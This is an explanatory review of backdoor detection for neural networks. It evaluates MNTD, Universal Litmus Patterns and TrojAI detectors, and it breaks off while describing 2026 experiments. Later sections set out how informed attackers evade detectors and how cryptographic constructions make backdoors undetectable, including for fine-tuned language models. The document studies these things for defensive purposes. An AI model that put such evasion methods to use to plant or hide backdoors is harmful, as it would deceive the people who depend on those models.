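Training MNTD for MNIST on one graphics card took almost 14 hours in total, at about 12 seconds for each shadow model and 125 seconds for the meta-classifier. Inspecting a model then took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse. At these speeds, MNTD takes less time overall only if the defender has more than about 860 models to inspect for the same task. That might suit a company that hosts models, but is unlikely to suit someone who has downloaded just one. The defender can save time by training fewer shadow models, since Xu and colleagues still got good results with 128 clean and 128 backdoored ones.

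Qiu and colleagues object that preparing MNTD takes more computing power than training a good model from scratch, which takes about an hour for a ResNet50. A user who has enough computing power for MNTD might therefore do better to train the model themselves. Their point about computing power is fair, but they overlook how little data the defender has. Xu and colleagues assume a defender with 1,000 images, and a network trained on those misclassifies most of CIFAR-10.

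### The original results

The main tests covered five tasks, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, recordings of ten spoken commands, electricity records from Irish homes and businesses, and film reviews. For each attack, Xu and colleagues trained 256 backdoored target models and compared them with 256 clean ones. They also tried a one-class version, which trains the meta-classifier only on clean shadow models and flags models that differ from them.

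| Task and trigger | AUC, MNTD | AUC, one-class version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, patch | 99.8% | 61.6% |
| MNIST, blended | 99.99% | 50% or less |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 92.0% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 95.5% | 73.8% |
| Speech, short segment | 99.9% | 87.5% |
| Speech, blended | 99.8% | 85.9% |
| Electricity, a few hours | 98.1% | 94.4% |
| Electricity, blended | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Film reviews, one or two words | 89.2% | 50% or less |

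MNTD averages 97.1%. Its results also hold for two binary classification tasks, electricity and film reviews, where Neural Cleanse's anomaly index is useless.

The one-class results show that training on clean models alone is almost enough to reach this performance on the electricity data, but for images and film reviews the meta-classifier depends heavily on its backdoored examples.

### Attacks outside the training distribution

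Xu and colleagues accept that their formula doesn't cover every backdoor, and they tested the meta-classifier on several kinds it hadn't been trained on.

Some backdoored models had new trigger shapes, including an apple, a heart and a watermark, which cover many more pixels than the training patches. AUCs were between 96.7% and 99.9% on MNIST and between 89.4% and 97.6% on CIFAR-10. However, each trigger is still a fixed mask with a fixed pattern, so the formula could produce it with a different choice of m. The results are evidence that MNTD generalises to new shapes, but not that it generalises to photo filters or other feature-space triggers.

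All-to-all attacks are a harder test, because every backdoored shadow model had a single target class. MNTD reached an AUC of 99.95% on MNIST and 98.6% on CIFAR-10, where Neural Cleanse had been close to chance. The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the one for ordinary patches. This is a little odd if the meta-classifier works by detecting unusually high scores for one class, since an all-to-all trigger favours no particular class.

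Two other attacks don't poison the original training set. TrojanNN alters a finished network by retraining it on reconstructed data. The latent attack plants a backdoor that stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model for a task the attacker anticipated. MNTD's AUC was at least 99% for both attacks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it was 98.9% for TrojanNN and 92.8% for the latent attack. The TrojanNN result is harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues don't mention retraining the clean models in a comparable way.

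### Universal Litmus Patterns

*Universal Litmus Patterns*, by Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, describes a similar detector. It also tunes at most ten inputs together with a classifier, using a population of clean and backdoored models. The classifier is simpler, with no hidden layer, and an extra loss term keeps the inputs smooth by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels.

Kolouri and colleagues used quite different model populations from MNTD's. They trained about 2,000 models for most of their data sets, and these were good classifiers, with about 99% accuracy on traffic signs and 80% on CIFAR-10. Every backdoor was specific to a single source class. They designed 20 small triggers by hand instead of sampling random patterns, and used ten for training and the other ten for testing.

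With ten patterns, the AUC was close to 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 90% or 96% on traffic signs depending on the network, and 92% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Replacing the tuned patterns with random noise lowered the AUC to 86% on MNIST and to between 54% and 59% on the other data sets. On MNIST, five patterns still gave an AUC above 95% when the ratio of poisoned to clean images was 1%, well below MNTD's range.

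Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each pattern becomes a collage of many possible triggers, so a backdoored network is likely to respond to some part of it. Detection was somewhat less accurate when the triggers differed in size from those used in training. On traffic signs, detectors trained on 7×7 triggers had an AUC of 83% for 5×5 triggers, and detectors trained on 5×5 triggers had an AUC of 80% for 7×7 ones.

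### Unfamiliar architectures and data

In MNTD's main tests, the shadow models had the same architecture as the target models. To test MNTD when the defender doesn't know the architecture, Xu and colleagues used six network architectures to classify photographs as cats or dogs. They trained the meta-classifier on five architectures at a time and tested it on the sixth. The AUCs ranged from 81% to 90%.

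Some of the six architectures are closely related, such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, so the unseen network sometimes resembled one used in training. But MNTD did as well on MobileNet and GoogLeNet, which had no close relative among the six, as it did on the others, with AUCs of 88% and 86%. The differences between the scores mean little because each score is based on only 16 clean and 16 backdoored models, which gives an AUC of 85% a standard error of about seven percentage points.

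A larger test came out much worse. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ArcGen*, trained MNTD on three architectures, with 256 clean and 256 backdoored shadow models of each, and tested it on those three and on three others. These are the AUCs for patch triggers:

| Architecture | Used in training | GTSRB | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple network | yes | 97% | 88% | 68% |
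| SENet18 | yes | 87% | 80% | 69% |
| ResNet18 | yes | 89% | 83% | 71% |
| MobileNetV2 | no | 57% | 61% | 58% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | no | 52% | 82% | 58% |
| EfficientNetB0 | no | 52% | 58% | 52% |

Universal Litmus Patterns had a lower overall AUC than MNTD on all three data sets. Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to the outputs. When they plotted the vectors that the queries produced, the vectors from each architecture fell in a separate region, so a vector from a network with an unfamiliar architecture may lie far from anything in the meta-classifier's training set.

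They were introducing a competing detector and had no particular reason to maximise MNTD's performance. Their results also depend on which architectures the defender trains on. With other combinations of two to four architectures, the AUC for EfficientNetB0 on traffic signs ranged from 47% to 68%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, MNTD's AUC for patch triggers stayed above 70% for all eight architectures, including five it wasn't trained on. The original 81% to 90% may therefore be typical of some tasks, but a defender can't assume it will hold for a new one.

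Xu and colleagues also trained the shadow models on different data. For MNIST, they used handwritten digits from another collection and still got AUCs of about 99%. For CIFAR-10, they picked ten similar classes from TinyImageNet, with camels in place of horses and rockets in place of aeroplanes. The AUC fell from 92% to 83% for patches but only from 95% to 94% for blended triggers. When Yang and colleagues changed both the classes and the architecture on ImageNet, MNTD's AUC for patches fell to between 57% and 76%.

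### The premise in the training set

MNTD assumes that the differences between clean and backdoored shadow models also separate clean from backdoored models in the real world. Other detectors trained on populations of models make the same assumption. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports that its detector, which classifies models by their weights instead of their outputs, needs enough representative training models and can perform worse when the inspected models differ from them.

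MNTD's design implicitly defines "representative". The table shows the design choices for the image tasks in the main tests, and whether Xu and colleagues tested alternatives. The training lengths come from Qiu and colleagues' reading of the released code.

| Property | Shadow models | Target models | Other choices tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | one small network per task | the same network | six networks for cats and dogs |
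| Data | 2% of the training set | a separate 50% | similar data sets |
| Training length | 100 passes through the data | 4 passes | none |
| Attack | poisoning, one target class | the same | new shapes, all-to-all, TrojanNN, latent |
| Poisoning proportion | 5% to 50% | 5% to 50% | none |

With 100 images per step, 100 passes through 1,000 images update the weights 1,000 times, as do four passes through 25,000 images.

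Researchers now also build test sets by sampling attacks from a list like this. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a similar strategy to MNTD's for its 288 test models, randomly combining trigger pattern, size, position and poisoning rate. Such a test set includes varied attacks, but not necessarily the same variety in how people train clean models.

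In the original tests of MNTD, Xu and colleagues trained the clean target models with the same settings, so these models differed only in their random starting weights. The backdoored targets used the same architecture and source data. This makes sense in a controlled experiment because it leaves the backdoor as the main difference between the two groups. But two models that a defender downloads may differ in other ways. For example, a developer may have trained a clean model for twice as long as an attacker trained a backdoored one, and the original tests include no such pair.

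Even the controlled comparison has a small flaw, because the poisoned images are extra copies that give a backdoored model between 5% and 50% more images than a clean one. If both make the same number of passes through their data, the backdoored model also gets proportionally more weight updates. The meta-classifier could lower its loss by detecting the extra training instead of the backdoor, and nothing in the procedure discourages this. Qiu and colleagues later varied the training of clean and backdoored targets separately, and small changes were enough to reduce the AUC to chance level.

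## Why MNTD's training models do not represent real ones

MNTD's shadow models differ from the models people download in training length, amount of training data and accuracy. Qiu and colleagues used the released code to test whether this matters. When the targets had the same small architecture as the shadow models and all differed from them in the same way, MNTD still ranked the targets well, but its cut-off no longer separated clean from backdoored models. When the clean and backdoored targets also differed from each other in training, the ranking failed too. It also failed on deeper, fully trained networks, even when the clean and backdoored ones had the same training length.

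### A cut-off that doesn't carry over

MNTD gives each model a score, and a defender needs a cut-off to decide whether a given model is backdoored. Xu and colleagues report AUCs, which don't require a cut-off. Their released code sets the cut-off at the median score of the models in the test set. This flags half of any batch, which suits a test set in which half the models are backdoored. In a batch of 100 models, two of them backdoored, it would flag 50. If the defender has only one model, the median is that model's own score, so comparing the two can't show whether the model is backdoored.

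Qiu and colleagues instead used the median score of the shadow models in the training set, which a defender would actually have. They trained five meta-classifiers for each data set, as the released code does, and applied each one to 256 clean and 256 backdoored targets for each type of trigger. These are the median scores for the shadow models and for the test set with patch triggers:

| Meta-classifier | MNIST, shadow models | MNIST, targets | CIFAR-10, shadow models | CIFAR-10, targets |
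| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −4.69 | 15.70 | −2.64 | 2.98 |
| 2 | −0.80 | 6.93 | −0.24 | 3.14 |
| 3 | −0.36 | 8.33 | 0.03 | 8.09 |
| 4 | −3.46 | 5.60 | −2.90 | 8.57 |
| 5 | −4.39 | 1.60 | −3.26 | 7.64 |

When the cut-off was the shadow models' median score, 49.8% to 52.5% of MNTD's verdicts were correct, and the results for blended triggers were just as poor. Flagging every model would give 50%, and MNTD seems to have done roughly that, since the targets' median score in the table is far above the cut-off in every case. Neural Cleanse makes the opposite error on two-class models, classifying all of them as clean.

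This can happen even when the AUC is perfect. Suppose three clean shadow models score −6, −5 and −4, and three backdoored ones score −2, −1 and 0. The median, −3, separates the two groups. The targets are better trained and all score 11 points higher, so the clean ones get 5, 6 and 7 and the backdoored ones 9, 10 and 11. Every backdoored target scores higher than every clean one, so the AUC is 100%. But every target also scores above −3, so the defender flags all six, including the three clean ones. A cut-off of 8 would separate the targets perfectly, but the defender can't work that out from the shadow models' scores.

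*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), by much of the same team, reports the same problem in a smaller test on CIFAR-10. The 20 clean and 20 backdoored models generally scored above the shadow models' median, so MNTD would have flagged the clean models too.

The defender can't fix this by adding a constant to the cut-off, because the gap between the two medians varies between meta-classifiers that differ only in their starting weights. Across the five meta-classifiers for each data set, the gap ranges from about 6 to 20 points on MNIST and from about 3 to 11 on CIFAR-10.

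A better approach would be to score some clean models that resemble the target and set the cut-off just above their scores. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* tests such a calibration, based on clean models alone, for its own detector. Its main results, however, use the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy on the models under test, which a defender couldn't know. For MNTD, the clean models would have to be trained as the target was, which is hard with the small data set that Xu and colleagues give the defender, as the low accuracy of the shadow models shows.

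### Training clean and backdoored models differently

Qiu and colleagues suspected the scores had shifted because the shadow models and the targets were trained with different settings. They kept the same meta-classifier and trained new CIFAR-10 targets, changing one setting at a time for either the clean or the backdoored models. The settings were the number of passes through the data, the batch size (the number of images per weight update) and the share of the training set used. Each test again used 256 clean and 256 backdoored models, with the same architecture as the shadow models.

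With the original four training passes, the AUC for patch triggers was 96%. It fell to about 50% when the clean models were trained for eight passes. When the backdoored models were trained for one pass instead of four, the AUC for blended triggers fell to 65%.

The AUC also fell when the clean models had a smaller batch size (32 instead of 100) or more training data, and when the backdoored models had a larger batch size (400) or less data. Qiu and colleagues attribute all of these results to the meta-classifier giving better-trained models higher scores. Training the clean models more, or the backdoored models less, therefore narrows the gap between the clean models' lower scores and the backdoored models' higher ones.

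With the original settings, a clean target gets 1,000 weight updates, while a backdoored one gets between 1,050 and 1,500 in the same number of passes because its training set includes extra poisoned copies.

| Change | Updates, clean | Updates, backdoored | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 1,050–1,500 | 96% (patch) |
| Clean models make 8 passes | 2,000 | 1,050–1,500 | about 50% (patch) |
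| Clean models use batches of 32 | 3,125 | 1,050–1,500 | lower |
| Backdoored models make 1 pass | 1,000 | about 260–375 | 65% (blended) |
| Backdoored models use batches of 400 | 1,000 | about 260–375 | lower |

With the original settings, a detector that only counted updates would have an AUC of 100% on both the shadow and target models. The original experiments therefore can't rule out that MNTD detects the extra training, although a 5% difference may have little effect on the outputs.

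These changes in training are ordinary. Two developers who know nothing about MNTD can easily choose batch sizes of 32 and 100, or train for different lengths of time. An attacker has little reason to stop after one pass over the training data, but a clean model trained twice as long as a backdoored one must be quite common.

### What the score measures

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the meta-classifier seems to score models higher for being well trained, not specifically for being backdoored. A backdoored model must learn both its ordinary task and the trigger, which is much easier. They suggest that backdoored models score higher because they have always learnt the trigger thoroughly.

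The reported figures for the shadow models show how such a cue could arise. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored shadow models classified only about 38% of clean images correctly, yet the trigger worked 82% of the time (86% on MNIST). The backdoored CIFAR-10 models had therefore learnt the trigger task fairly well, while the clean ones had learnt no task well. A meta-classifier could separate the two groups by checking whether a network had learnt anything well, for example by how confident its outputs were. That rule would wrongly flag clean models with good accuracy as backdoored.

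If MNTD's score mostly reflects how much a model has learnt, that would also explain some of the surprisingly good results that Xu and colleagues report. MNTD detected all-to-all backdoors on CIFAR-10 better than ordinary patches, which is less puzzling given that an all-to-all model also trains on extra poisoned copies. TrojanNN also involves extra training, because it retrains a finished network.

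The score can't reflect the number of updates alone. If it did, clean models with 2,000 updates would outrank all the backdoored ones, and the AUC would be near zero instead of 50%. The AUC should also have been near zero in the test where the backdoored models made a single pass, but it was 65%. Either the backdoor itself or the trigger task must have raised the scores, and the two effects are hard to tell apart because a network can learn a simple trigger in very few updates.

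To separate these explanations, the defender could train clean models on extra copies of images that carry a random pattern but keep their correct labels. These models would get as much additional training as the backdoored ones and see the same patterns, but would have no backdoor. If their scores stayed low, MNTD would be detecting backdoors. Qiu and colleagues don't report such a test.

Kolouri and colleagues' results are some evidence that the problem lies in MNTD's shadow models rather than the general method. They trained their Universal Litmus Patterns on good classifiers, and on MNIST the patterns still worked well when the poisoned images numbered only 1% of the clean ones. An extra 1% of data is unlikely to make a model look noticeably better trained, so the patterns probably detected the backdoor.

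### Fully trained networks

The targets in these tests were still poor classifiers. For a more realistic test, Qiu and colleagues trained 20 clean and 20 backdoored VGG11 networks on all of CIFAR-10 until their accuracy levelled off. VGG11 has 11 layers, while the shadow models had seven. Qiu and colleagues then compared the same backdoored models with clean models trained for twice as many passes through the data.

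| Models | Passes | Clean accuracy | Median score | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored | 50 | 79.84% | 45.18 | – |
| Clean, equal training | 50 | 80.02% | 46.83 | 43.2% |
| Clean, longer training | 100 | 80.65% | 82.86 | 13.3% |

With equal training, MNTD did no better than guessing. Its AUC was 43%, but with 20 models in each group the standard error is about nine percentage points, so the difference from 50% could easily be chance. The backdoors worked on 99.99% of triggered images, so a weak attack does not explain the result.

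An AUC of 13% means that a random backdoored model scored higher than a random clean one only 13% of the time. The score did distinguish the two groups, but in the wrong order. Reversing every verdict would raise the AUC to 87%, a decent result for a detector. But the defender would have to know that the clean models had trained for longer, because with the original settings the same reversal would lower the AUC from 96% to 4%.

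The extra 50 passes raised the clean models' accuracy by only 0.63 percentage points but nearly doubled their median score, so the score doesn't measure how well trained a model is, if "well trained" means accurate. A more likely explanation is the size of the logits, the raw class scores that the meta-classifier receives. Training with cross-entropy tends to keep increasing the logits after accuracy has stopped improving, because the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in answers that are already correct. Larger logits would then tend to push the meta-classifier's score further from zero. This would also fit the overall pattern on CIFAR-10, where median scores are around −3 to 0 for the shadow models, 3 to 9 for the small targets, and 45 or more for VGG11. Qiu and colleagues don't report the size of the logits, so this explanation is a guess.

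If this explanation is right, a simple change might fix part of the problem. The defender could rescale each model's outputs to a common size before passing them to the meta-classifier, or train the shadow models for randomly chosen lengths of time so that confidence no longer indicates a backdoor. Either change might lose useful information, since backdoors may also affect how confident a model is.

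The first VGG11 result doesn't show which difference caused the failure, because these networks had a different architecture from the shadow models, were trained on 50 times as much data and received about 25 times as many updates. The architecture alone might explain the failure, since Yang and colleagues found MNTD close to guessing on CIFAR-10 when the architecture was missing from its training set. The second result is more informative because the AUC dropped by another 30 points when only the clean models' training length changed.

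### Why MNTD's own tests looked better

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on unfamiliar architectures and with shadow models trained on different data, and its AUC mostly stayed above 80%. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) accordingly described MNTD as apparently able to detect attacks on architectures outside its training set, and made a similar comment about Universal Litmus Patterns. These results contradict those of Qiu and colleagues less than they seem to.

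In the original tests, the clean and backdoored targets differed in little but the backdoor. If an unfamiliar architecture raises all their scores by ten points, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, even though the shift would make a fixed cut-off useless. Replacing the defender's CIFAR-10 images with similar classes from TinyImageNet affects the meta-classifier equally for both groups of targets. The AUC can still fall if the meta-classifier relies on features that the new models lack, which may be why it fell somewhat for patches.

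The shadow models in the data test were even less accurate than usual. Those trained on the substitute images classified only 34% of CIFAR-10 correctly, and those trained on the substitute digits classified 82% of MNIST. MNTD's high AUCs in these tests are therefore good evidence that it can rank targets trained the same way without accurate shadow models. They don't show that it can compare targets trained differently, as models from different developers usually are.

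The architecture test had another advantage because the meta-classifier trained on five architectures at once, so features specific to one of them would have been of little use. Training did not similarly discourage features that depended on training length, because all the shadow models for a task made the same number of passes over their data.

Ma and colleagues also ran MNTD's released code on their horizontal class backdoor and found it only slightly better than guessing. They attribute this to using a different number of passes and a different batch size from those of the shadow models. If they are right, the result is weak evidence about the horizontal backdoor, because MNTD would probably have done just as badly with an ordinary patch. This result, the quantization study and the tests by Qiu and colleagues are not independent, because the teams overlap.

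### Detectors on other people's models

The TrojAI programme offers a more independent test. Research teams built detectors using labelled sets of clean and backdoored models, and the organisers ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen. The models in a round differed in 50 recorded properties on average, so the teams had far more varied examples than MNTD's shadow models. The detectors used different methods, and many of them reconstructed triggers, but all had been tuned on example models.

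The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* found that many of these detectors coped well with changes in architecture and source data but were "extremely sensitive" to the learning rate and the number of training passes. They were also sensitive to model accuracy, trigger type and noise level. The sensitivity to the number of passes agrees closely with Qiu and colleagues' findings on training length. The results for architecture look better than those of Yang and colleagues, but the TrojAI teams could usually train on several architectures, and the test models probably used the same ones.

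The organisers also ran detectors from three image-classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, on one another's models:

- One team's detectors from the August round did well on that round's models, carried over a little to December's and did poorly on February's.
- By December, several of the same team's detectors worked on both the August and December models, but none did well on February's.
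- Its February detectors did well on the February and August models and were "somewhat reasonable" on December's.
- Another team's December detectors did well in their own round and poorly in both of the others.

The first team's progress suggests that a detector can learn to handle more varied models if it trains on them. But results in one round poorly predicted results in the next, and all the tasks were image classification. The teams had to do substantial new work to move to text or reinforcement learning.

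These comparisons used cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a detector gave to the correct answer and penalises confident mistakes heavily. A detector whose scores have all shifted can therefore do badly even if it still ranks models well. This may explain some of the failures between rounds, which a new cut-off might have fixed. The organisers later reported the AUC as well, to avoid penalising detectors for poor calibration alone.

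A detector that applies a linear classifier to a model's weights ranked a set of reinforcement-learning agents quite well, with an AUC of 89%. But its cross-entropy was 0.69, or ln 2, so its probabilities scored no better than assigning 50% to every model.

Overfitting was also a problem. In the February round, three early submissions from one team did very well on the models they were trained on and poorly on unseen ones. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the unseen ones, and it was the first to reach the round's target. Developers with only one population of models might never notice overfitting, because they would have no unfamiliar models to test on.

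### When the starting weights differ

The linear weight classifier shows how much a detector can depend on a training detail unrelated to backdoors. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Two networks trained from random weights can compute the same function with their neurons in different orders, so the weight at a given position in the table can play a different role in each. Networks fine-tuned from the same trained model mostly keep that model's neuron order, so their weights remain mostly comparable position by position.

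The classifier can sort the weights in each layer by size before comparing models. Sorting removes the effect of the weights' order, but also any information that order contained. The table shows the AUC with and without sorting. The first four rows come from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, whose models started from random weights. The other three come from a TrojAI round, where the models typically started from the same pretrained network.

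| Models | Unsorted | Sorted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, small network | 54% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 71% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | 44% | 90% |
| TrojAI, MobileNet | 96% | 94% |
| TrojAI, ResNet | 100% | 80% |
| TrojAI, vision transformer | 98% | 81% |

Sorting greatly improved detection on three of the four sets that started from random weights. It made detection worse on the TrojAI models, especially the ResNet and the vision transformer. The right version depends on how a model's training began, so a defender who has only the model may have to guess which to use.

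These figures also come from a favourable test, because the classifier was tested on models from the same population as its training models. The test labels of the 2022 competition were unavailable, so the evaluation held back 10% of each task's 250 training models and averaged the results over several trials. The results therefore don't show how well the classifier would do on models from another source.

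Unfamiliar triggers seem to be less of an obstacle than models trained in unfamiliar ways. In a separate test on 400 models trained on clothing images, the classifier was trained on backdoors with one trigger (a checkerboard or a watermark) and had an AUC of up to 99% on backdoors with the other. MNTD also did well on new trigger shapes. Researchers who test a detector mainly on new attacks may be testing the kind of change it handles best.

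### Fine-tuned language models

The TrojAI rounds extended to language models, including a round of large ones fine-tuned to produce a fixed response to a trigger phrase. A backdoored model could enter that round only if each of its triggers had an attack success rate above 95%. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* similarly excludes unsuccessful attacks from its test models. These filters make the labels cleaner, but detectors are then trained and tested only on strong backdoors.

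The organisers later tested detectors on the models they had left out. For an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, they ran every submission received up to March 2024 on backdoored models whose triggers worked much less reliably. The AUC typically fell by less than five percentage points.

The results for large language models were very different. The organisers found 12 backdoored models that still did well on ordinary tasks but whose triggers all had success rates below 95%, and ran each team's best detector on them. Four of these detectors had perfect AUCs on the original test set, but their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

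Twelve models are too few to measure the drop precisely. The cause is also uncertain, because the organisers varied the learning rate, the number of passes and the method of fine-tuning when they made these models. Models with low attack success rates may also have been trained more lightly, in which case the detectors could have failed because of the training settings that also caused problems for MNTD. The cause hardly matters to a defender, since an unreliable trigger is still useful to an attacker who can try it many times or whose model has many users.

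None of this directly tests MNTD on language models, where its approach would be hard to apply. Training 4,096 shadow models would take a separate round of fine-tuning for each, half of them with planted backdoors. Detectors that inspect weights can be trained on fewer models, but in the TrojAI rounds they tended to become less effective as models grew. TrojAI did not cover models above about seven billion parameters, so its results do not show whether a detector trained on small models would be useful on the largest ones.

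## Attackers who know the detector, and proofs of undetectability

Most of the failures described so far involve attackers who ignore the detector. Evasion is easier for an attacker who takes the detector into account, because the published papers explain what each scanner measures as a sign of a backdoor, such as the size of a reconstructed trigger. Many sets of weights can produce the same backdoor, so the attacker can search for one that keeps the measured quantity in the normal range for clean models.

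The attacker can also run a published scanner on private models before releasing one. A detector's assumption withstands this only if the attacker must give up something, such as clean accuracy or attack success, to keep the scanner's measurement normal. Evading ABS seems to require some sacrifice, since the models that Liu and colleagues trained to resist it lost clean accuracy.

Neural Cleanse seems to constrain attackers less. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, wrote backdoors directly into the weights of MNIST models. They cut Neural Cleanse's detection rate to 10% or less with an attack success rate above 98%, or to zero with a success rate of 93%. They used larger or less reliable triggers, so the result is better evidence against the assumption that triggers are small than it is evidence that handwriting the weights helps a backdoor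 evade detection.

### MNTD against an informed attacker

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD, their own detector, against an attacker who knew everything about it, including the meta-classifier's weights and the ten tuned queries. Because the meta-classifier is a neural network, this attacker can calculate how any change to the backdoored model would affect the score, and can keep the score low during training. The resulting models always evaded MNTD, with negligible loss of clean accuracy and attack success.

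The defender could keep the meta-classifier secret. Xu and colleagues also designed MNTD-robust for attackers who know the method but not some random numbers that the defender keeps secret. It gives the meta-classifier random weights and keeps them fixed while tuning only the queries. The defender can draw new weights for each scan and reuse the shadow models.

In the test of MNTD-robust, the attacker knew the whole procedure but not the defender's random weights or the queries tuned to them. So the attacker had to draw other random weights, tune another set of queries to them, and train the backdoored model to evade this substitute detector.

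| Task and trigger | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, patch | 99.4% | 88.5% |
| MNIST, blended | 99.5% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 97.0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 84.4% | 75.6% |
| Speech, short segment | 96.6% | 88.9% |
| Speech, blended | 91.9% | 90.5% |
| Electricity, a few hours | 99.9% | 97.3% |
| Electricity, blended | 99.97% | 88.8% |
| Film reviews, one or two words | 96.8% | 94.8% |

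MNTD-robust did worse under attack on all nine tasks, and its average AUC fell from 96% to 89%. Xu and colleagues remark that trying to evade detection sometimes made a model easier to detect, but this is true only when MNTD-robust's results under attack are compared with plain MNTD's results on ordinary backdoors.

Randomisation clearly helped, but this attacker trained against only one substitute meta-classifier. Xu and colleagues don't report a harder test, in which the attacker prepares for many possible meta-classifiers at once. Keeping the queries secret can also be difficult. If the attacker hosts the model and the defender has only query access, the attacker receives the ten queries during the scan, so the defender shouldn't use them again. The AUCs also come from clean and backdoored models trained with the same settings, the favourable condition behind MNTD's other good results.

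### What "undetectable" means

Hong and colleagues believe that no defence can stop every backdoor, but that for any single backdoored network there is a defence that detects it. The second claim is trivially true, since a program could compare the network's weights with a stored copy. A useful definition of an undetectable backdoor therefore can't refer to a single model.

Cryptographers compare two distributions of models instead. An honest training process produces a different clean model each time it runs, because it uses random numbers, and the attacker's process similarly produces different backdoored ones. A test receives a model from one of the two processes and must decide which. Its advantage is

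| P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model) |

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. A test that flags 50% of backdoored models and 30% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.20. If both kinds of model are equally common, it is right 60% of the time.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test, including those nobody has invented yet, has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. This definition describes what happens as models grow, so on its own it gives no figure for a network of a particular size.

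### The theorems of 2022

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that undetectable backdoors exist if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company could secretly sell customers a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

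Their most general theorem applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Such functions are enough to build secure digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier behaves exactly like the original unless its input contains a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the two differ.

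Both versions would therefore give the same outputs on MNTD's ten queries. Any trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed from the backdoored version would work just as well on the original, so it would not be evidence of a backdoor. However, this theorem guarantees undetectability only against black-box tests, which query the model without examining its weights. Someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide.

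Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorems cover tests that receive all the weights and the training data, but for a much narrower range of models. These are networks with one hidden layer of random weights, in which training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker leaves the training algorithm and data unchanged and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. For a method called random Fourier features, the tampering is undetectable if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve even for quantum computers. A similar result holds for networks with ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero, if a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis is hard to solve.

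In the random Fourier network, the trigger is a small change, the same for every input, that flips the classifier's answer. This is close to what Neural Cleanse looks for. Neural Cleanse's premise implies that a small trigger exists, but not that a search can find it. The lattice assumption rules out any efficient search that finds this change in backdoored networks but nothing like it in clean ones, because such a search would distinguish the two.

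The fixed trigger also has a drawback for the attacker, because anyone who sees one triggered input next to its original can copy the trigger. The signature backdoor avoids this, since seeing valid signatures doesn't help anyone forge a new one. In 2022, it was an open question whether a backdoor could both resist this copying and be undetectable to white-box tests.

Most neural networks also start from random weights, but training changes all of those weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor could survive such training.

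### Sparse backdoors in pretrained networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) claims to extend the white-box guarantee to pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers. Its attack alters only the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

The claim depends on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis. The task in this problem is to decide whether a collection of vectors is pure random noise, or noise that varies slightly more along one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. Trying every set of coordinates would take far too long, since there are about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 coordinates out of 512. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method works when the extra variation is faint enough, but nobody has proved it.

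In the backdoored model, some of the weights are random noise plus a faint component along such a hidden direction, and the trigger is matched to that direction. In the clean comparison model, those weights are only noise. Choudhary and colleagues prove that any efficient test that could tell the two models apart could also solve the statistical problem. Their guarantee is weaker than those of 2022 because they show that a test's advantage approaches zero as the layers get wider, but not how quickly.

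The most debatable part is the comparison model, a noisy copy of a trained network, because ordinary training doesn't produce such a model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, since the noise hardly changes the network's predictions and a sound detector must therefore pass the noisy copy as clean. They conclude that such a detector can't reliably flag the backdoored model either.

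That argument works if a detector must never reject a harmless model. But a website that hosts models could reject any model whose weights seem to contain added noise, on the grounds that honest developers rarely have a reason to add it. The theorem doesn't rule out a test for the noise. A defender who has the original network could also compare it with the submitted model and see that someone had altered the weights, though not whether the alteration was harmless.

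Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on nine combinations of network and data set, with ten backdoored models and ten noisy copies for each. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and ViT is a vision transformer.

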